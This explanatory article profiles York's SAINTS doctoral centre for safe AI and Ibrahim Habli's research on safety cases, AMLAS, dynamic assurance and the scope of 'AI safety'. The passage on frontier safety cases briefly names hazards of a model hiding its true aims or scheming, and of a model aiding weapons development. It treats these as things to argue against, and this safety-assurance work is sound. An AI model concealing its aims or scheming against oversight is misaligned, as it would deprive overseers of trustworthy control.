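# Ibrahim Habli and the academic team of SAINTS, York's doctoral centre for safe AI

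## What SAINTS is, who runs it and how students are supervised

SAINTS is a centre at the University of York that trains PhD students in the safety of artificial intelligence. Ibrahim Habli, a professor of safety-critical systems in York's Department of Computer Science, directs it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body, funds it. The acronym comes from the centre's original title, which included the the phrase "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems". The university now uses a shorter title on the centre's home page, *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)*, where it describes SAINTS as the UK's first multidisciplinary PhD programme devoted solely to AI safety.

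A centre for doctoral training is a funded programme that admits PhD students in yearly cohorts and trains them together. In a more traditional British PhD, an applicant finds a supervisor, agrees a project and works largely within one department. SAINTS recruits from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology, and its students spend much of their first months in the same classes.

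The centre's vocabulary comes from engineering. A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, or damage property or the environment. Habli's examples in the University of York's *Professor Ibrahim Habli* include medical devices, aeroplanes, power plants and satellites. Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers commonly set out the result as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For a hospital infusion pump, the argument might be that no single fault can cause an overdose, and the evidence would include test results and an analysis of possible faults.

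That approach works less well when the system being assessed changes, as an AI system may. In their outline proposal for SAINTS, summarised by UKRI (2023), Habli's team gave the example of an AI-enabled cancer-screening service that would have to adapt to advances in medical knowledge and to regional differences in how patients move through diagnosis and treatment. Each adaptation could put patients at risk or build in health inequalities along racial or economic lines. If developers retrained the screening model, for example, it could miss more cancers in one region than the old version did, even if its average accuracy held steady. The evidence in the original safety case would not reveal this, because it comes from the old version.

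The system's surroundings also change. Staff learn how far they can rely on it, organisations rewrite their procedures, and people may hand over more of the decision than anyone planned. The proposal gives the example of a car whose driving features move from human supervision to full autonomy. Habli's team therefore set out to train people to design a system safely and keep it safe throughout its working life.

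The SAINTS proposal was one of 32 outlines that UKRI invited to the full round of its 2023 competition for AI doctoral centres, after panel meetings on 25 and 26 April. York already had the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, had set up with the university in 2018. According to the foundation, the programme's team saw a need for a supply of PhD graduates in AI safety assurance. York's first call for applications closed on 17 January 2024, and the first students arrived that September. The plan is for 60 students in five yearly cohorts of about 12. That would bring the total to around 36 by September 2026, when the third cohort was due to start, but these are targets, not enrolment counts. The UKRI competition's £117 million is the total for all the winning centres.

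### Who holds which job

The 2023 proposal lists eleven people, all at York, with Habli leading the grant as principal investigator. The table gives each person's post and the date of the latest evidence for it. It also includes Laura Fearnley, a philosopher who was not on the proposal, and a careers lead whom York does not name.

| Person | Post in SAINTS | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim Habli | Director | July 2026 |
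| Ana MacIntosh | Director of operations, lead for partnerships | Between July 2024 and April 2025 |
| Jo (Ioanna) Iacovides | Research lead | April 2025 |
| Laura Fearnley | Research co-lead | August 2025 |
| Colin Paterson | Training co-lead, lead for professional and academic skills | Between July 2024 and April 2025 |
| Richard Wilson | AI lead | September 2025 |
| Jennifer Chubb | Responsible AI lead | June 2024 |
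| Phillip Morgan | Lead for legal training | July 2024 |
| Cynthia Iglesias Urrutia | Lead for equality, diversity and inclusion | July 2024 |
| John McDermid, Zoe Porter, Thomas Stoneham | On the proposal team; no separate post given | April 2023 |
| Unnamed member of the academic team | Careers lead | July 2026 |

Information about several of these roles comes from interviews that are now about two years old. The interviews were still on the centre's blog in July 2026, but that is weak evidence that nobody has changed jobs since.

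Habli and MacIntosh split the running of the centre. In the staff interviews that accompany the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, Habli says the director's duties include strategy, the budget and external relationships, along with supporting training, research and outreach. MacIntosh leads the professional staff who run SAINTS day to day, from recruitment through graduation to contact with alumni. She also looks after the partner organisations, which may want placements, sponsorship or help finding recruits. A centre manager, Helen Poyer, and a coordinator, Alex Blundell-Joyce, joined in the summer of 2024.

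A core management team is responsible for research strategy. Iacovides, who studies how people interact with computers, said in the University of York's *Meet Dr Jo Iacovides* (2025) that she helped shape the centre's long-term vision and research priorities, and that she would support research careers. Four months later, the university's *Meet Dr Laura Fearnley* (2025) introduced Fearnley as research co-lead, with similar responsibilities. The two probably now share the job, although Fearnley's interview does not name the other lead. Audible's listing for *The Silver LAIning*, a podcast on ageing and AI, also calls Fearnley co-lead.

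Paterson designs the programme of study, which must give a lawyer and a machine-learning specialist who start on the same day enough common language to discuss the same hazard. Wilson oversees the two AI courses, and Morgan leads the legal training. Chubb, a sociologist with a background in philosophy, coordinates training in responsible AI. According to the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb* (2024), her work concerns responsibility in science and how the public sees new technology. She also helps students write action plans for responsible research and reflect on their time with partner organisations. Iglesias, a health economist whom the University of York (2024) introduced in July 2024, provides academic leadership in the health sciences and oversees how the equality strategy works in practice.

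Some of these jobs also affect who supervises whom. In the University of York's *Meet Professor Richard Wilson* (2025), Wilson says that he helps select projects, recommends supervisors in AI and advises project teams on the technology. Morgan coordinates the supervisors from the law school. The leads for each discipline can therefore connect students with supervisors from well beyond the eleven people on the proposal.

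### From application to thesis

Applicants to SAINTS do not need to find a supervisor first. In *SAINTS CDT*, its FAQ for 2025 entry, the University of York asks applicants not to contact the investigators, because the investigators take part in selection.

SAINTS selects students in two stages, according to the newest rules in the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Applicants first complete an online form about their qualifications, work experience and skills in AI and teamwork, and send an expression of interest that connects their ideas to one of the centre's research themes. York anonymises these applications before its academics assess them. Applicants who pass this stage travel to York for a panel interview and a group event, where assessors watch how they collaborate in round-table discussions.

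Earlier applicants went through three stages. In the University of York's *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024), Prenika Anand, who joined in the first cohort, recalls an initial screening, then an expression of interest with a research proposal, then an interview and group assessment. For 2025 entry, York kept three stages, asked for academic references at the last one, and offered an online event to people who could not travel. It has since moved the expression of interest into the first stage, where academics assess research interests before they know who the applicants are.

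The usual entry requirement is a first-class degree, or an upper second with a master's, though York also considers relevant work experience. Applicants need basic programming skills but not a computer science degree, and the centre runs a boot camp before term for those who lack those skills. The PhD takes four years full-time or eight part-time. York pays the fees and a tax-free stipend, listed as £20,780 a year on the newest admissions page. It limits the number of funded places for international students. The competition for 2027–28 entry was due to open in November or December 2026.

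Students start discussing research ideas with a supervisor only after they receive an offer, and each project falls within one of two broad themes. The first, lifelong safety, covers systems that change in use. Its topics are safe retraining, testing for uncertain environments, monitoring, and dynamic safety cases, which people monitor and revise while the system is in service. The second theme covers systems that act with increasing independence. Its topics include how to pass control safely between a person and a machine, and how people can keep effective oversight. The themes match the two kinds of change in the cancer-screening example, in the model itself and in how much people leave to it.

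Anand's case gives some idea of how far a project can move. Her focus shifted from ageism to safety, though she was still concerned with older people. After a master's dissertation at Oxford on digital technology and social isolation among older adults, she applied in search of a programme where she could study AI and ageism. When SAINTS presented a public discussion in June 2026, York Festival of Ideas' *AI, Care and Psychological Safety for Older Adults* (2026) gave her doctoral topic as the psychological harms of AI and psychological safety in human-AI interaction, with a view to assisted-living technology.

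Taught courses and teamwork take up much of the first six months, with both group and individual assessments. Anand found the first month's interdisciplinary training pitched at absolute beginners in each subject. Everyone therefore has to sit through an introduction to their own field, but it is hard to see how else a philosopher and an engineer could examine each other's assumptions. After six months, students spend more of their time on team research and their individual PhDs, though some skills teaching continues.

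Under the 2023 proposal, every student was to have a supervision team from several disciplines, including industry experts who would help turn practical experience into collaborations. York's current admissions page refers mostly to "your supervisor", in the singular, who suggests direction and monitors progress. It also offers input from mentors at partner organisations "wherever possible". The two descriptions are compatible, because a team normally has a main supervisor, but they don't show how often a student has, say, a lawyer and a computer scientist supervising the same thesis.

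Each student can also do a "research exchange", a period of work with a partner in industry or the public sector. The Lloyd's Register Foundation specifically mentions secondments to regulatory and policymaking organisations. York counts more than thirty partners, including international companies, AI developers, government bodies, regulators and charities. They also supply data, case studies, guest lectures and access to facilities, and some expect to hire graduates.

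One SAINTS partner is NATS, the air traffic control company, which handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year. It wants to support its controllers with AI, but its systems need approval and continual assessment. Sarah Dow, who manages research and development capability at NATS, said the company supports SAINTS because it will have to assure the AI parts of its safety-critical systems as well as develop them. York and NATS had already worked together for five years, including on a prototype in which controllers and an AI system share tasks.

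The PhD ends, as most do, with a long document: a thesis of 80,000 words.

### A railway paper and a drone studentship

Poppy Fynes, a SAINTS student, wrote a paper on driverless trains with senior York staff. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) lists her as the fourth of five authors. Josh Hunter, John McDermid and Simon Burton belong to York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, and Mia Dempster belongs to Leeds Law School. Siemens Mobility supported the work, and the train drivers' union ASLEF cooperated with it.

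The team starts from a shortage of data. Existing collections of railway images show what a camera on a train sees, but they leave out signal states and timetables, which a driver also needs. Detecting distant signals is also difficult. A driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 miles per hour means 220 to 440 metres away. A detector based on one of the public datasets produced no valid detection on the team's images of British signals at 400 metres.

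Their alternative is to build knowledge of a particular route into the system, much as human drivers learn a line before they work it. They divide a journey into states, such as cruising or braking, and call the cues that mark the change from one state to the next "milestones". The edge of a platform, for instance, marks the change from cruising to approaching a station. What matters most to the next decision depends on the state, so the team gave each observation a weight that varies with it. The model then picks the most probable next control input, $\hat{I}$, by this rule:

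$$\hat{I} = \arg\max_I \; P(I)\prod_{o} P(o \mid I)^{w_o}$$

Here $P(I)$ is the probability of an input before any observations, $P(o \mid I)$ is the probability of observation $o$ given that input, and $w_o$ is the weight of the observation in the current state. If every weight is 1, the rule is ordinary naive Bayes, which treats all observations as independent and equally important. A weight of 0 removes an observation. In the cruising state, speed and the speed limit each have a weight of 1.5, while the rate of acceleration has a weight of 0.1.

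The team ran 25 simulated journeys from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle, collected over two million data points and compared the weighted model with naive Bayes. While the train was cruising, naive Bayes predicted the right input 65–75% of the time and the weighted model about 80%, or about 90% when it could also use the previous inputs. When the train had to change speed, accuracy rose from about 85% to 95–99%. In a state that checks the engine, the weighted model was right about 60% of the time, against 65% for naive Bayes, but reached about 85% when the team added previous inputs.

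Hunter and colleagues call the results promising, and they are promising within the simulator. But a railway professional who knew this route set the weights, and the team tuned them for the best results, so another line would need its own weights. The memory of previous inputs, which accounts for some of the largest gains, has also proved hard to reproduce outside the simulator. The paper contributes to a method for assuring autonomous trains, but it does not show that any such train is safe.

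The paper is even weaker evidence about supervision. It shows that Fynes published with McDermid, who was on the centre's proposal team, while Fynes was at SAINTS, and that the centre's grant supported some of the authors. It does not identify Fynes's supervisors or Fynes's part in the work.

McDermid is also the contact for a PhD studentship on drones, the University of York's *Safety of AI for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. UKRI funds it, with support and a stipend top-up from QinetiQ, a British defence technology company that assures drones before they enter service. It aims to connect York's existing frameworks for assuring AI with the airworthiness certificates that aircraft need. The student would take on one of several questions, such as how to produce evidence about machine learning at graded levels of rigour. DO-178, the aviation software standard, has levels like these and requires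 more evidence where a failure would be worse. Another question is how to continue assurance after delivery, so that operators can update a drone quickly without losing confidence in its safety.

This studentship appears to be separate from SAINTS, although its subject would suit the centre and the student would work in the same building, the Institute for Safe Autonomy. York advertised the project with its topic already chosen, whereas SAINTS settles projects after the offer. Only people who pay home fees could apply, and they needed enough computer science to succeed on the programme, while SAINTS admits some international students and takes people from other disciplines. The advertisement does not mention SAINTS, and it names McDermid as the person to email with questions, not as the supervisor. The studentship is better evidence of the industrial research around the centre than of how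 the centre supervises its own students.

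## Ibrahim Habli's career and research on safety cases

Ibrahim Habli first worked in industry on large geographic information systems, mainly for the energy sector. According to his University of York profile, he then worked at the Rolls-Royce technology centre for systems and software engineering. In 2009 he completed a PhD at York on the model-based assurance of safety-critical product lines. A product line is a family of products that share parts, such as engine controllers that reuse the same software. An argument that the software is safe in one product may not hold for the next, and much of Habli's later work is about how changes to a system or its setting affect its safety argument.

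In 2015 the Royal Academy of Engineering awarded him a fellowship to work with NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England, on how to produce evidence that digital health systems are safe. He has sat on committees for the aviation software standard DO-178C, for the car industry's guidance on safety cases, and for Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety cases. He is now research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy and director of SAINTS.

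Habli told the University of York that he had wanted a centre like SAINTS for more than a decade. He imagined people from several disciplines working together on the safe and ethical use of intelligent systems, but he was just starting his career at the time and "no one listened". He said that he and his colleagues could have spent the SAINTS years on another safety method, but they saw little point in one that nobody was trained to apply.

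York already had a lot of influence on safety standards, though Habli's colleagues took several of the leading roles. In *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, its submission to the UK's 2021 research assessment, the University of York says that Tim Kelly joined the British committee for ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, to draft its material on safety cases. John McDermid was lead author of Defence Standard 00-056. York and Jaguar Land Rover founded the car industry's working group on safety cases, and Uber used GSN for its self-driving cars. York says the projects and products it influenced are worth more than £100 billion, but that figure doesn't measure York's own contribution. The university wrote the submission to demonstrate its impact and included letters from organisations it had worked with. The submission is good evidence that engineers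 use York's methods, but not that the methods prevent accidents.

### A safety case for an AI that advises on treatment

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the developer or operator has to argue that the system meets it. This suits technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it.

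Habli, McDermid and three co-authors built such a case for a medical AI in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team took a published model that recommends doses of both. The model uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose the actions that earn the most reward. It learned from hospital records, with a reward of +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, plus interim rewards for signs of recovery.

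The team began with the steps for giving a drug on the ward. A doctor proposes a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through these steps using prompts such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". For vasopressors they found six hazards. One was a sudden change between consecutive doses, which can cause dangerously low blood pressure if the dose falls and strokes or an irregular heartbeat if it rises. They listed 19 possible causes, from a kink in the line to a model that never learned to avoid sudden changes.

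They then checked whether the published model had this fault. They used data from MIMIC-III, a large public database, taking 20,938 patients for training, 2,149 for tuning and 2,160 for the final test. The team counted a dose change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as hazardous. This is roughly a jump from no drug to the highest dose band in one step. Clinicians had made such a change for 60 of the test patients, or 3%, while the model recommended one for 756, or 35%.

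The team made two alterations. They gave the model the change from the previous dose as an input, and they added a term to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\lambda_2 \max(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\; 0)$$

Here $V_{\text{change}}$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty. A change of up to 0.75 carries no penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the size of the change. After retraining, 170 patients (8%) had a hazardous recommendation, a reduction of 77.5%.

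This is a large improvement, but 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The safety requirement said only that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", with no figure, so the team had to judge whether 8% was close enough, and decided it was. The test also used past records and counted recommendations, not deaths or complications. The team had not run a randomised trial.

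A GSN diagram shows the argument as a tree. Claims go in rectangles, strategies for splitting a claim into smaller ones in rhombuses, and references to evidence in circles. A diamond marks a part not yet developed. The table below simplifies the team's case and adds, for illustration, the pilot study, the alarm tests and the assumption about doctors.

| Part | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 (top) | Doctors can give vasopressors with the model's advice at an acceptable risk | Claims 2 and 6 |
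| Context | Adults with sepsis in intensive care; the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the model's | Description of the workflow |
| Strategy | Take each hazard in turn and argue that the barriers against it work | List of hazards |
| Claim 2 | The barriers against sudden dose changes work | Claims 3, 4 and 5 |
| Claim 3 | The model seldom recommends a sudden change | Results for 2,160 test patients |
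| Claim 4 | Doctors reject unsafe changes | Pilot study; assumes that doctors accept at most one sudden change in ten |
| Claim 5 | Pumps and nurses catch faults in delivery | Alarm tests and training records |
| Claim 6 | The barriers against the other five hazards work | Still to develop |

A reviewer can now see which claims to challenge. "Seldom" in claim 3 means 8% of patients, a rate a hospital might reject. Claim 6 has no support yet, so claim 1 isn't established either, however good the evidence about sudden changes is.

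### The charge of paperwork

A team can also fill in a tree like this after deciding that the system is safe. The 2009 Nimrod Review, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, found that a safety case had become paperwork that confirmed what its authors already believed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the same failure "paper safety".

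York's researchers responded with confidence arguments. People who claim a system is safe must also argue, separately, that their evidence is trustworthy. For claim 3 above, they would have to explain why records from one American database should predict what happens in a British hospital. This makes a gap harder to hide, though someone who has already made up their mind can write a biased confidence argument too.

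The sepsis study is a better reply, because its hazard analysis led to a change in the model, which paperwork written after the event could not have done. The analysis led the team to look for sudden dose changes, and they changed the model after finding them in 35% of patients. But this is one study on past records, and no comparison team built the same model without a safety case.

There is little robust evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and say that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, citing an earlier review of practice across industries, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016). Habli, Alexander and Hawkins likewise observe in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that supporters have relied on theories of argument and plausible common sense. In his York interview,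 Habli explains that safety is hard to measure because success means that nothing bad happens. That explains why the evidence is limited, but regulators still have to decide whether to require safety cases without strong evidence that they reduce accidents.

### When an assumption fails in service

Even an honest safety case can go out of date. Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed a way to deal with this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. A later paper that builds on the idea, *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment*, describes the aim as checking again while the system runs that the design-stage assumptions still hold.

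For example, in the sepsis case, Jia and colleagues had the doctor propose a dose first, partly so that a later trial could measure how much the model influences doctors. They suggested that hospitals could drop this step once they trusted the model. Suppose a hospital does so and tracks how often doctors accept a sudden change that the model recommends. The safety case assumes they accept at most one in ten, but after some months the rate reaches three in ten.

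The model hasn't changed, so the evidence for claim 3 still holds, and so does the evidence about pumps and nurses. Claim 4 has failed, because its evidence came from doctors who had to think of a dose for themselves. That undermines claim 2, and through it claim 1. The hospital brings back the old step while it investigates. It might then program the software to hold back any change above 0.75 until a second clinician agrees, run a new pilot, and rewrite the context and claim 4 to match. If the new evidence is no better, the hospital has to turn the model off.

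With an ordinary safety case, the hospital might find the problem at the next scheduled review, or after a patient was harmed. Standards already require operators to revise their safety cases after a change, but *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* notes that they give little advice on how, and that one change can force many others. A dynamic case links each measurement to the claims that depend on it, so the hospital knows which parts to revisit, though this helps less with assumptions that nobody wrote down.

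Progress has been slow. The four-page 2015 paper ends by describing what a formal version would need. Eight years later, *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) still described ongoing work on how to account for changes in operation. The sepsis team said its method did not yet extend to a system in use, although some members had worked on operational monitoring before.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

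Monitoring is of limited use if the original evidence was poor. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which Habli co-wrote with five others, sets out how to produce that evidence for one machine-learned component of a larger system. AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a piece of the safety argument. For a car that must detect pedestrians, the stages are roughly as follows.

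1. Scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole car and decide which of them the component must meet. One might be that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the component identifies the pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. Safety requirements. The team translates this into things it can measure in a model. The guidance gives the examples of locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and across a defined range of lighting. Experts review the translation, or the team tries it in simulation.
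3. Data management. The team specifies data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. For the car, this could mean pictures from the right camera height, at all times of day.
4. Model learning. Developers train the model, test it on the internal test data and justify the choices they made.
5. Model verification. The team checks the model against each safety requirement, using the data it set aside for this purpose.
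6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the wider system and test it there, since a model that works on a test bench may be too slow on the car's own computer.

The stages run alongside development, and a failure in one can send the team back to another. If verification shows that the model misses people at dusk, the team may need more pictures taken at dusk, or it may find that the lighting requirement was wrong.

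The guidance cites a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure to show why balanced data matter. The model performed very well overall, but its training data were 93.6% male. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed the problem before training. In another example, a medical model made 30% fewer errors after its developers replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists agreed on through adjudication.

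AMLAS relies on the safety work on the whole system to set the acceptable level of risk, and assumes that this work is sound. It is mainly for models that are trained once, on labelled examples, before they go into service. Hawkins and colleagues thought that it might also help with reinforcement learning, particularly the stages on requirements and data. York's researchers later applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, another sepsis system that uses reinforcement learning, according to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*.

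Other engineers have used AMLAS in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS requires. Producing that evidence for one component is a lot of work for a small company, which still needs a safety case for the rest of the car.

The people around the machine are even easier to leave out. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects supported by York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, in fields from farming to space. Only one, on AI for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had used a method to study the wider work system, such as staff, tasks and organisation. The sample covers one programme, and the reviewers judged the projects afterwards by a standard that many had not set out to meet.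 Still, these teams had funding specifically for safety assurance, which suggests that a method for components will not by itself get engineers to study the wider work system.

### The BIG argument

The BIG argument is York's attempt to combine the social, engineering and technical parts of a safety argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that developers work with the people affected to weigh safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means that these parts inform one another. "Grounded" means that measures such as accuracy must connect to established safety practice, which starts from hazards.

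Habli and colleagues divide the safety case into four linked arguments. The widest is about ethics and uses York's work on ethics assurance. The next covers the system and its surroundings, including backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight, and uses SACE, York's 2022 method for autonomous systems in complex environments. Of the two below that, one covers models trained for a specific purpose and uses AMLAS, and the other covers general-purpose models.

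The links matter most when something changes. In the sepsis example, a clinician's claim that the system will not recommend a vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure depends on a technical claim that training penalises such advice. If engineers weaken the penalty to improve average results, the clinical claim needs to be reviewed. If the hospital starts treating a different group of patients, the engineers may have to change the penalty.

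For general-purpose models, the evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. If a hospital replaced its sepsis model with a large language model, the developer's tests might show that the new model refuses to help with biological weapons, but not whether it recommends safe doses. The hospital would still need an argument about its own patients and staff.

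Habli and colleagues write that a general-purpose model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". For example, a test may show that a model could help a novice develop a biological threat, but the danger depends on whether the novice has access to the model, hostile intent and the resources to act on its answer. This is a fair point, and it means there are several places to intervene. It is less reassuring when a developer releases a model for anyone to download, because the developer then has little control over the systems people build around it.

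The general-purpose argument is also the least developed of the four. York has its own method for each of the other three, but for this one it relies on templates that Habli and colleagues call preliminary. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, lists sixteen arguments that developers of advanced AI might use. It rates them for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none gets full marks on all three.

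### What frontier developers have borrowed

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have adopted the term "safety case". Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Feakins and colleagues, all three at SAINTS, argue that this work departs from established practice in ways that undermine its justification. The work relies on the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record does not support safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

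Their main complaint is that much of the frontier work starts with a finished model and relies on tests that failed to find dangerous behaviour to show that the model is safe to deploy. Aircraft makers test too, but an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

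They also find faults in how people build the arguments. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Another paper implies that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think the reverse may be true, since a more capable and less transparent model needs a more careful organisation around it.

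The old criticism that safety cases are just paperwork has come up here as well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing safety cases would have bad effects on how researchers think, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his objection only if developers start the case early and let it change what they build.

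Their own example is a GSN argument that a frontier system will not lead to a catastrophe. It covers two hazards: a model that hides its true aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each hazard has controls for development, deployment and after deployment. For the weapons hazard, developers cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so they train the model to refuse. Because that training is imperfect, they also add further safeguards and name someone who must decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The evidence comes from published research on various systems, so the example shows how an argument could be structured but is not a safety case for any particular model.

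Extinction is harder to fit into the method. Safety engineers normally combine a harm's likelihood with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction would seem to be infinite. They suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution that reduces the risk costs too much, so the rule sets no limit and someone would have to set one on other grounds.

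Other work in 2026 has moved partway towards York's approach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats arguments from risk as one type among several, alongside comparisons with other systems and arguments from what a model can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is closer to York's approach. Its authors were surprised that an argument from a model's inability to scheme did not begin with the list of hazards that safety engineers would expect. Their full example, for a developer called RobotCorp, supplies the missing analysis by going through the ways harm could occur and adding controls for them.

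## What Habli and McDermid count as AI safety

To argue that an AI system is acceptably safe, people must first decide which harms the argument has to cover. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Most of this definition comes from older safety engineering, and its difficult word is "harm". Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and what they get in return, so Habli wants the people affected, or their representatives, to help decide.

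Safety engineers traditionally tried to prevent accidental death, injury and damage to property. Habli and McDermid (2024) write in *AI Safety* that over the past two decades engineers also came to include psychological harm, such as burnout among air traffic controllers, and then damage to the environment. They write that AI has added biased recruitment, misinformation, sudden job losses and dependence on a few powerful companies, and that people now call all of this "AI safety". Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, that the British government uses the term to cover deliberate harm as well as accidents.

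### Five scopes and six scenarios

Habli and McDermid set out five ways to define the scope of AI safety and apply them to six scenarios. The table lists the definitions from narrowest to widest, and each row adds to the one above it.

| Scope (number in the article) | What counts as a safety problem | Scenarios it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional (2) | Physical or psychological harm to people, and physical damage to property or the environment | A self-driving car misreads stop signs and crashes |
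| Refined (3) | Wider harms, such as discrimination, that end in physical, psychological or environmental harm | Health screening matches the existing service overall but works worse on dark skin |
| Direct causation (4) | Wider harms that directly cause those outcomes | A system that advises doctors weakens trust in their judgement |
| Comprehensive (5) | Wider harms that contribute indirectly or form part of the context | AI-generated fake news erodes confidence in independent regulators |
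| Broad (1) | Any ethical, legal, social, political or economic harm | A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations; AI-generated content undermines confidence in election results |

They prefer the comprehensive scope because the broad one might overwhelm existing methods and the traditional one leaves out too much. The comprehensive scope focuses on physical, psychological and environmental harm, and it includes fairness as part of safety and problems such as misinformation as possible causes of injury.

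Suppose fake news about a medicines regulator leads a patient to stop believing its warnings, keep taking a dangerous drug and fall ill. A safety team would have to show how a loss of trust could injure patients and what might prevent that, but it would not have to measure public trust in general. This is close to what safety engineers already do.

Habli and McDermid set no limit on how long or how unlikely the chain of causes may be, so it is hard to know where the comprehensive scope ends. They include the fake news but say only that biased sentencing "might also be relevant", because its direct impact is harder to establish. That seems the wrong way round. A biased recommendation can keep someone in prison for longer, and prison can damage their health, so the chain is shorter than the one from fake news to a sick patient. If any plausible chain counts, the comprehensive scope is almost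 as wide as the broad one, but if the chain has to be likely, the fake news may be excluded too.

A biased prison sentence is unjust even if the prisoner comes out healthy, but the comprehensive scope would cover only harm to health. Habli answers that such wrongs matter whether people classify them as safety or responsible AI issues. That is reasonable, but a court could then complete a safety review and still need a separate review of fairness.

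Harm to the people who label training data is also hard to classify, because Habli's definition covers harm from use and this harm happens before anyone uses the system. Habli and McDermid recognise that a model might be safe enough to use even though its development raised ethical or legal concerns. It is unclear from their five scopes where those concerns belong. A review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation takes a wider view of AI safety that includes exploitative conditions for data workers.

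The comprehensive scope is therefore more useful as a method than as a definition of the field. An engineer using it starts from an injury and traces its causes, but it doesn't establish in advance which causes belong to the field.

Habli has revised his account of AI safety since he first deposited *On the Meaning of AI Safety* in October 2023. In the March 2024 version (Habli, 2024), he wrote that AI safety should be "both expansive and specific" and should consider everything from social bias to physical accidents. In the 2025 version, he dropped that phrase and asked engineers to include wider harms "where causally relevant".

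*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" has widened, and does not choose a definition. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for words such as "bullying" that come to cover new kinds of behaviour and milder cases. Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has spread in both ways, to new concerns such as systemic injustice and human extinction and to milder ones such as everyday emotional wellbeing. A wider meaning can lead to fuller risk assessments, and it pushes developers to specify which harms they mean. It can also overload the field and help companies present ordinary model improvements as safety work. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the change is good or bad overall.

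Other researchers do take sides. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed mainly peer-reviewed work and found concerns far beyond extinction. They want AI safety to have closer ties with traditional safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object that treating the field as a branch of safety engineering excludes projects that belong in it.

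### Upstream and downstream

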